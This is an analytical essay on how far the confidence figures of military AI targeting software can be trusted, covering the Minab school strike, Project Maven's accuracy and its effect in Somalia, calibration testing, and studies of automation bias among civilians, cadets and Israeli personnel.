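Some US rules have required more certainty than any estimate can give. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told the magazine that in 2015, planners of the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria said it could take over 45 days to get a target approved, because for some targets they needed 100 percent certainty of zero collateral damage. He also recalled that restrictive rules led the US to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Afghanistan, and asked how many people had died as a result. Software that too often reports other people near a target would also lead to missed opportunities.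 Overestimating and underestimating the chance that a target is alone can both do harm, but a mistaken strike can't be undone, whereas an army can usually look again after a missed opportunity.

### Palantir's tools

Palantir's search tool, Collateral Concern Check, deals mainly with buildings. The company's engineers say it always searches the No Strike List, a worldwide list of certain civilian facilities, along with the data sets the user selects. The user, they say, decides how many times to run it during targeting. The list can be out of date, so Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs and social media posts. An engineer said the AI detections in Palantir's other tool, Target Workbench, can track "transient civilian presences" that users might otherwise find hard to capture.

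A vendor made these claims at an exhibition, and a demonstration doesn't establish how many civilians a tool misses. A mandatory search for schools is still a sound idea, because it takes little effort and could prevent a disastrous strike if one of the lists contains the school. But a list of facilities can only indicate what a building is for, so finding no school within 200 metres doesn't show whether the target is alone in a house or has visitors.

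Deptula doubts that such tools would be useful in a war with China, where the US might face thousands of targets a day and the most valuable ones would be in deeply buried command centres away from civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official warned the magazine that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk. The official's point seems stronger to me.

 Fixed military sites can have civilians next door too, as the strike on Minab later showed.

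### Counting people by their phones

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly estimated civilian presence from mobile phones. Human Rights Watch describes a system, first reported by the New York Times in October 2023, that tracked more than a million phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. A map divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured to show the extent to which residents had left. Officers told journalists that the military used this information to help decide what it could do in a given place and which types of weapon to use.

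Given a population of about 2.3 million, an average block would have held some 3,700 people before the war. A count at that scale is useful for judging whether a district has emptied, but too coarse to show whether a man in a courtyard is alone. Suppose 80 percent of a block's residents have left, and records list ten people at one address. The simplest estimate is that two remain, but the chance that the house is empty depends on whether people left separately or together, which the phone count does not show. If each person decided separately, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. If all ten left or stayed together, it is 80 percent, with a 20 percent chance that all ten are still there.

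Phones can also disappear from the map while their owners stay at home. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, Gaza's only power station had stopped, and bombing had damaged the phone network. If half of the people still in the block cannot charge their phones, then when the count shows 20 percent remaining, the true figure is 40 percent, and the estimate for the house should be four people instead of two. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, fewer than one for every two residents, so planners have to guess how many people without phones are with each phone they detect.

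The starting population may also have been wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data included population figures for each of the 620 blocks that were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm the data's purpose, but the data resembled reported descriptions of the monitoring system and appeared to be partly for projecting civilian harm.

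A second tool, which reports call "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, often his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further technical details. The alert may help locate the man, although he may have lent his phone to someone else. An alert for a family home is also a reason to expect that he is not alone, since other people live there.

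### The right man and nobody else

In the opening example, the chance that the man was both the right one and alone lay between 77 and 87 percent. If two events have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that both occur lies between *p* + *q* − 1 and the smaller of *p* and *q*. The table shows what the estimates of 90 and 87 percent, if calibrated, imply on average for 100 such strikes.

| | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors coincide as often as possible |
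|---|---|---|---|
| Right man, alone | 77 | 78.3 | 87 |
| Right man, others present | 13 | 11.7 | 3 |
| Wrong man, alone | 10 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Wrong man, others present | 0 | 1.3 | 10 |
| At least one error | 23 | 21.7 | 13 |

Every column has an average of 10 wrong identifications and 13 strikes with other people present. In any particular hundred strikes, anywhere from 4 to 16 wrong identifications would be normal.

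The two errors are probably related. Haze that blurs a face can also hide a child, and an informant who gives the wrong address is wrong about both the man and his household. Such causes move the result towards the right-hand column. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors, the chance that the man is correctly identified and alone is about 81 percent.

Other causes work in the opposite direction. If the man sought lives with a large family, and the man most often mistaken for him is a night watchman, then a correct identification makes it less likely that the man is alone. The commander needs the chance that the man is alone *if he is the right man*, which in this case is below 87 percent. If the identification is 90 percent likely to be correct, the difference is small, because this chance can't fall below 77/90, or about 86 percent. If the identification is 50 percent likely to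 be correct, it could be as low as 74 percent. Software that separately estimates the probabilities that he is the right man and that he is alone doesn't provide this chance, and multiplying the two probabilities would overstate the chance of success.

Fewer strikes with an error do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. In the right-hand column, 87 strikes go as intended, but ten of the other 13 hit the wrong man and endanger the people around him.

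### Kabul and Minab

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), so the attackers were wrong about their target and other people were within reach of the weapon. The Pentagon afterwards built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Their checks include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing who is present, and finding less risky ways to attack.

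The worse failure came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. JURIST's *UN demands investigation into US-Israeli strike on Iranian girls’ school* (2026) cited an early figure of 168. Amnesty International counts 156, including more than 120 children, and the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported more than 150, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

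Reports trace the strike to outdated target data, not to an AI confidence score. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US still classified the site as military. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule.

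The delay between estimate and impact was therefore years rather than minutes. Software that read the database without error could still have treated the school as a naval facility. An estimate of how many people were there would also have been wrong if it had started from the number of sailors at a base.

The role of AI is less settled than the role of the database. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. He argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

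Officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the attack, had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. The two accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the record and misplaced faith in the software may have made them less likely to notice the error.

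Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has caught some anomalies.

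The UN mission went further in September 2026 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times, reports the mission's finding that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission concluded that the US acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. If this is right, the planners made assumptions about who was there and what the building was without adequately verifying them.

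The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. What is publicly known about the Pentagon's findings therefore still comes largely from anonymous officials.

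US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If 99.9 percent of the entries on a list that long are correct, one is still wrong, and no one can tell from the average that it is a school.

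## Have the figures been checked against what happened?

Too little is public to say whether military systems are right nine times in ten when they give a probability of 90 percent. The reported figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme for finding targets, measure how often it identified objects correctly, not whether its confidence scores were calibrated. Classified calibration tests may exist. Records of past strikes are a poor substitute for such tests, because armies seldom investigate the people they didn't attack and often rely on their own judgement of who the dead were.

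### What a check requires

Checking the scores requires a record of each score, an independent account of what happened, and many cases. The army has to save each score when the software produces it, along with the software version and the exact claim, since "90 percent" could be the probability that a man has been correctly identified or that he belongs to an armed group. Whoever establishes the outcome shouldn't know the score or rely on the data used to produce it. Staff reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's list, but it isn't clear that they met either condition.

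Suppose a system shows 90 percent but is right only 85 percent of the time. By the usual standard, testers want a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the score is accurate and an 80 percent chance of noticing when it isn't. The number of verified cases they need is

*n* = (1.96 √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 316.

Testers would need 61 cases to detect a true share of 78 percent and about 1,860 to detect one of 88 percent. Every case needs a score close to 90, so if only one output in ten has such a score, testers need about 3,160 outputs to get 316 cases. Testers who want separate answers for day and night need 316 cases of each.

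*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the targeting software Maven could make 1,000 decisions in an hour. At that rate, 316 decisions would take about 19 minutes, but investigators could need months to find out the truth about 316 people.

### Whom the army investigates, and who labels the dead

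Armies learn most about the people they attack, and they don't choose those people at random. Suppose software gives each of 1,000 men a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, and the army strikes the 200 whom an informant has also named. Of those 200, 190 (95 percent) are fighters, as are 640 of the 800 men it leaves alone. In total, 830 of the 1,000 men (83 percent) are fighters, so the software's scores were too high, but a tester who looked only at the strikes would conclude that they were too low.

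Selection can also make software look worse than it is. If investigators open a case only after a family complains, mistakes will make up a larger share of their files than of all strikes.

Someone also has to determine whether the dead were fighters or civilians. Suppose strikes kill 400 men whom a system rated 90 percent likely to be fighters. Investigators establish that 240 were fighters and 40 were civilians, but can't identify the other 120. The share of fighters is 90 percent if they count all 120 as fighters and 60 percent if they count them all as civilians.

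| How testers count the unidentified dead | Share of fighters |
|---|---|
| As fighters | 90% |
| Left out | 86% |
| As civilians | 60% |

An army that counts unidentified dead as enemies would find this software perfectly calibrated. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), however, write in *Rethinking the Drone War*, a book on US counterterrorism strikes, that under international humanitarian law a casualty whose identity is in doubt should count as a civilian. That rule is a sensible way to protect people, but it can make a score look worse than it is. Testers should report the results of counting both ways, here 60 and 90 percent, and treat a wide gap as a sign that the investigation isn't good enough.

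The Drone Papers, a series in The Intercept based on classified documents, contains a real example of such labelling. It reports that US forces killed 155 people over five months of a campaign in northeastern Afghanistan. Nineteen were intended targets, which the military called "jackpots". The military classified the others, at least 136 people, as "enemies killed in action", its label for anyone killed in a strike who was not the intended target.

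The documents give a success rate of 70 percent, calculated by dividing the number of jackpots by the number of operations, which implies about 27 operations. Dividing the jackpots by the number of people killed gives 12 percent. Some of the other 136 may have been fighters, since a person can be a lawful target without being the intended one, but a label applied to all of them doesn't show that any were. If software had predicted before each strike that no civilians would die, a tester who relied on these labels would have marked every prediction correct.

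These strikes predate Maven, and people can misread video even when no software is involved. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an attack on a pickup truck in Somalia on 1 April 2018. A US task force had watched the truck and logged when each "adult male" got in or out, but it mistook a 22-year-old woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, for a man. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) first admitted that the strike had killed civilians a year later, after an Amnesty International investigation, and blamed the delay on a reporting error. Until then, anyone checking the task force's judgement against AFRICOM's public account would have missed the mistake.

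AFRICOM's own reviews leave a wide range of possible error rates. Somaliweyn's *In rare admission, US Africa Command says it killed 2 civilians* (2020) describes a report on 97 strikes between February 2019 and March 2020. The command had assessed claims of civilian casualties from 27 of the strikes and accepted one. The share of strikes that harmed no civilians is 99 percent if that was the only true claim, and 72 percent if civilians were harmed in all 27. Software that had given each strike an 87 percent chance of harming no civilians could have been much too pessimistic or much too optimistic.

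Unreported harm would lower both ends of that range. Al-Shabaab, the armed group that AFRICOM is fighting, bans civilians in its territory from having smartphones, which makes evidence hard to collect. AFRICOM accepts a claim only if civilian harm is more likely than not, and says that calling a claim "unsubstantiated" doesn't deny that harm may have occurred. Anyone testing calibration therefore has to treat the outcome of an unsubstantiated claim as unknown.

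Airwars estimated in 2020 that US strikes in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, while AFRICOM had counted two (The Intercept, *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, 2020). Part of the gap may be due to whom military investigators interview. 1619 Education cites a 2020 study of civilian casualty incidents since 2001, which found that the US military had not investigated most of them, and that when it did, it interviewed its own personnel but almost never victims, survivors or their families.

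A recent case has the same weakness. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* relays an Al Jazeera report on 10 to 12 alleged civilian deaths near a Somali town in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed carrying out strikes in the area but found the evidence insufficient to link them to the deaths. It didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. The cause is hard to establish because there was also ground fighting, and a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency couldn't determine which forces had killed whom.

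AFRICOM has also made outside checks harder. In 2025 it cut back on publishing casualty figures, citing operational security, according to Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025). Its commander said anyone could still report civilian harm through its website.

### How accurate is Project Maven?

Early reports of Maven's accuracy range from about 80 percent to less than 10 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, cites the 2026 book *Project Maven* by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who writes that the first models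 detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Both accounts could be right, because accuracy depends on the images the software analyzes.

According to later figures that The Kyiv Independent attributes to Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so closer to 60 percent of the time, dropping to 30 percent in snow. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. All of these figures reached the public through journalists, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without the test pictures.

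An operator can't judge from the 60 percent alone how far to trust a detection, because that also depends on how many other vehicles the software labels as tanks.

Accuracy figures also do not establish whether the confidence scores are calibrated. Maven's low accuracy in snow would be less dangerous if its confidence scores dropped in snow as well, because an operator would then know to look again. A system with 60 percent accuracy can therefore be safer than one with 80 percent, provided its scores drop when it is likely to be wrong and people act on them.

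Speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy. Whitworth said that a 20-person targeting team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but he may have meant only that the team produced more targets in less time. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked about Maven's performance in the war with Iran.

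A correct detection can also contribute to a deadly mistake. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were friends on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A test of object detection would count this as a success for Maven because there was a vehicle, regardless of who was inside.

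### Somalia before and after Maven

Civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, but the data can't show that Maven caused the increase. Namir Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017, when Manson says the military introduced Maven there, with the two years after. Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis together in November 2026, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

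| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

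The share of strikes with civilian casualties rose from one in seven (about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes) to one in five (about 31 of the 153 later ones). This rise could be chance, because the difference is 6 percentage points and the margin of error is about 11. Hiiraan Online describes Airwars' data as an important source but warns that its broad criteria for including strikes risk attributing other forces' attacks to the US.

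The rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The Intercept's article acknowledges that the rules changed, that lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors.

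The timing isn't clear evidence that Maven was responsible either. Airwars earlier reported that the increase began in July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. Special operators in Somalia then found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, which cites Manson. They later found that it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles. Some strikes in the "after" column therefore probably took place without Maven's help.

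Looser rules may explain much of the change. The US also relaxed its rules for airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2017. Crawford (2020) found in *Afghanistan’s Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* that the number of civilians killed by US-led airstrikes rose by 330 percent from the last year of the Obama administration to the last full year of data under Trump, and she attributes the increase to the new rules.

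Maven could still have contributed, because one of its purposes is to find more targets, which could lead to more civilian deaths overall even if each identification became more accurate. Shabibi's conclusion is narrower than the article's headline suggests. He finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge, since the advocates should have to support their claim, but these data couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

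A better study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because, according to the article, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, which now runs much of Maven, told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon.

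### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In at least one case, the US military said it couldn't tell whether AI had been involved either. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to identify where there might be threats.

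One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and the Department of Defense sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent then asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error.

A spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars calls this an apparent contradiction. Both statements could be true if nobody kept a record of AI use, but then the lack of any indication would be little reassurance that AI wasn't used.

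The case doesn't show that AI made a mistake. Maven may have played no part in the strike, or it may have correctly detected a vehicle that people then decided to attack. Because al-Rawi was standing near the car, the failure may have been more like an error in the opening example's 87 percent than in its 90. An investigator would need to know what the software detected, what score it gave, and whether anyone had assessed who was nearby.

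Central Command's second answer matters for the other strikes too, because if the military can't tell which ones used AI, it can't work out how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong or compare the AI's scores with the outcomes. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says none so far has examined the technology used in choosing the target.

At least one agency has improved its labelling. Whitworth later said that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. The disclosure would help an investigator learn that software was involved, but testing calibration also requires the score and the software version.

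### Testing the scores without waiting for strikes

Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that AI systems are hard to test in traditional ways, because formal methods and simulations can assess them only partially and their inner workings are opaque. It also says the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. US Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, then commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, said of the war in Ukraine, "At the end of the day, this became our laboratory."

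Opacity hinders calibration checks less than most other tests, because testers can count how often a network's 90 percent scores are right without knowing why it gave them. Finding out what was true is harder. To test object recognition, an army can fly drones over its own vehicles in snow, dust and fog, since it knows what each vehicle is. This wouldn't reproduce an enemy's decoys, but it would show whether confidence drops along with accuracy as the weather gets worse.

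Ratings of people are harder to test. An army could draw a random sample of everyone the software has rated, including people with low ratings and people it never attacked, and have a separate team investigate them without seeing the scores. Arrests, defections and captured membership records would settle some cases. If the team could settle one case in five, it would need to start with about 1,580 people rated near 90 percent to get 316 verified cases. The people in the settled cases might differ from the rest, so the team should also report how many cases it couldn't settle.

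Some of the necessary records exist. CNA has examined thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out what led to civilian harm. In one, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them. Such records can help engineers understand typical errors, but calculating an error rate also requires a count of comparable cases that went well.

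Intelligence agencies can check people's probabilities in the same way. Mandel and Barnes did this with forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, and their results offer a human baseline. An army could build its own baseline by asking analysts for a percentage before they see the software's, then comparing both with the outcomes.

Forecasts are often easier to check than ratings of suspected fighters. Anyone can check in January whether a government fell by December as forecast, but nobody may ever establish whether a man killed in a strike belonged to an armed group.

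## Do the people who decide trust the figures too much?

Some do, but experiments so far don't show that soldiers generally defer to software. In two experiments, civilians reversed most of the answers that a robot contradicted, even though its advice was random. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about 8 percent of the time. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software recommended it than when people did. Nobody in these studies was in combat, and neither the robot nor the cadets' AI gave its confidence as a percentage.

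Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice too readily. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Firing at the wrong man because the screen shows a match is an error of commission, while assuming that a courtyard is empty because no alert appeared is an error of omission. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may also have made an error of omission.

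### Why a percentage may invite deference

A percentage can look more exact than the evidence behind it. If an analyst says a man is "probably" alone, a commander is likely to ask how the analyst knows. But a figure of 87% on a screen looks like a measurement, even if it comes from 15 mornings of watching him and the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

Accepting the number also saves work. To check Christo's rating of seven, the analyst in the Airwars story would have had to read the rest of the evidence and find someone who spoke the dialect. People are probably most tempted to skip such work when the evidence is hard to interpret, which is also when a check is most useful.

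Time pressure makes this worse. A reviewer can do little more than agree or refuse in three minutes, or in the 20 seconds that one officer described for Lavender. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. The argument is plausible, but the commentary includes no estimate of how many errors such overrides miss.

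Sharing responsibility among several people can weaken each person's check. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4 percent. But if each relaxes because the other will also look, and catches only 40 percent, together they miss 36 percent, compared with 20 percent for one careful reviewer working alone. The same can happen when an analyst assumes the software has already done the checking.

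An operator can also trust a figure too much because he misunderstands what it means, even when he is neither lazy nor hurried. If he reads a similarity score of 90 as a 90 percent chance that this is the right man, he will reach a wrong conclusion however carefully he reasons, so telling him to be more vigilant won't help much.

### What the rate of agreement hides

A high approval rate alone can't establish that operators rubber-stamp a machine's output, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. We would also need to know which recommendations were right. Suppose software makes 100 identifications, of which 90 are right, and three analysts each accept 90 of the 100.

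| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Analyst B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Analyst C | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 11% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong advice that an analyst accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that he rejects. Analyst A catches every error. Analyst B does no better than someone who rejects ten identifications at random. Analyst C accepts every error and rejects ten correct identifications, so he both over-relies and under-relies on the software.

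An analyst who accepts wrong advice from the software isn't always deferring to it, because they might have made the same mistake without it. Experimenters check for deference by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then seeing whether they change their answer when the advice is different. An army can't do this with its records unless analysts write down their own judgement before they see the software's advice.

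### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) framed their task as a drone warfare simulation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

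The robot disagreed with participants in half of the trials, whether or not they were right. It had introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its advice was random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
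| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all trials fell by about half as much as the table suggests, or roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. This is still a large loss from advice that contained no information.

Whether the participants behaved unreasonably is harder to say. Suppose someone is right 72 percent of the time and believes, wrongly, that the robot is right 85 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then whenever the two disagree, she should think the robot is right with a probability of

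(0.85 × 0.28) / (0.85 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.72) = 69 percent,

so switching makes sense to her. She had little chance to discover her mistake, since the experiment gave no feedback on accuracy. The number of disagreements was a clue, but a weak one. A random adviser would disagree with her about six times in 12 trials, and one with 85 percent accuracy about four times. The better adviser would still disagree six or more times in about one experiment in five.

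The results are therefore best read as measuring how much people trust an unfamiliar machine when they can't check its answers. Participants trusted the robot a great deal. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, on average.

The influence was strongest on people who were unsure. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had averaged 66 percent confidence at the start, compared with 49 percent for those who switched. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although the agreement was random too. A commander who hears that the software agrees with a confident analyst could be counting the software's output twice, because it may have raised the analyst's confidence.

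The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9 percent of contradicted identifications when the robot was an animated humanoid, and 65.1 percent when it was a machine whose assessments appeared in a text box. An ordinary targeting screen might therefore have almost as much influence. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they engaged seriously with the task.

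They also acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armies detect threats, and recommend repeating the work with military personnel. Remembering a symbol is unusual because the picture itself contains no evidence to check, whereas an analyst can zoom in on a truck or ask for another camera. But some real judgements are just as hard to check, such as the translation of a dialect the analyst doesn't speak.

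### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants learned the distinguishing features and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then did ten rounds in which the features were partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

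People changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. This isn't directly comparable with the 58 and 67 percent in the robot experiments, which count only the cases in which the robot disagreed. If the aircraft advice was right half the time, it contradicted participants half the time, however accurate they were. Assuming that almost nobody abandoned an answer the advice had confirmed, people changed their answers in about 46 percent of disagreements.

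People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 19 percent for the people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those in the middle of the scale, and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers rely on it more before further training makes them more careful. But these figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse.

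The harder rounds, with less time and more hidden features, raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 points. That fits the idea that pressure encourages deference, but the experiment can't separate the effect of less time from that of more hidden features.

People who did worse in practice also switched their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched over 25 percent of the time, and those who had got them all right did so 18 percent of the time. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task are more likely to be wrong on their own.

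In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could have worked out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 percent and 15 to 21 percent, don't overlap.

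The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The higher rates are the relevant ones for an army that wants to know what happens when its software makes a mistake.

Military training may explain part of the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, so a typical member of the public lost little by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the difference remained, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training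 made the difference.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, because a tested system deserves more confidence than an untested one. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions. The cadets could not have known this, but the result suggests that a vendor could increase reliance on a product by describing it reassuringly, without improving it.

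The same paper reports that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, with aversion rates of 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for the public. These rates look much too high. The researchers count 229 of the cadets' 516 easier rounds with AI advice as rejections of right advice, but the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, or 258. If the cadets did about as well as in practice, they already had the right answer in some 200 of the 258, which leaves only about 60 in which they could have rejected right advice. In most of the 229 rounds, then, the cadets probably gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it, and kept it. The evidence about wrong advice is sounder, because a person who switches to a wrong answer has clearly followed the AI.

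### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

The largest study of serving personnel found more scepticism towards software than towards people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The aversion decreased when the system explained its recommendations. Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a post on his security blog.

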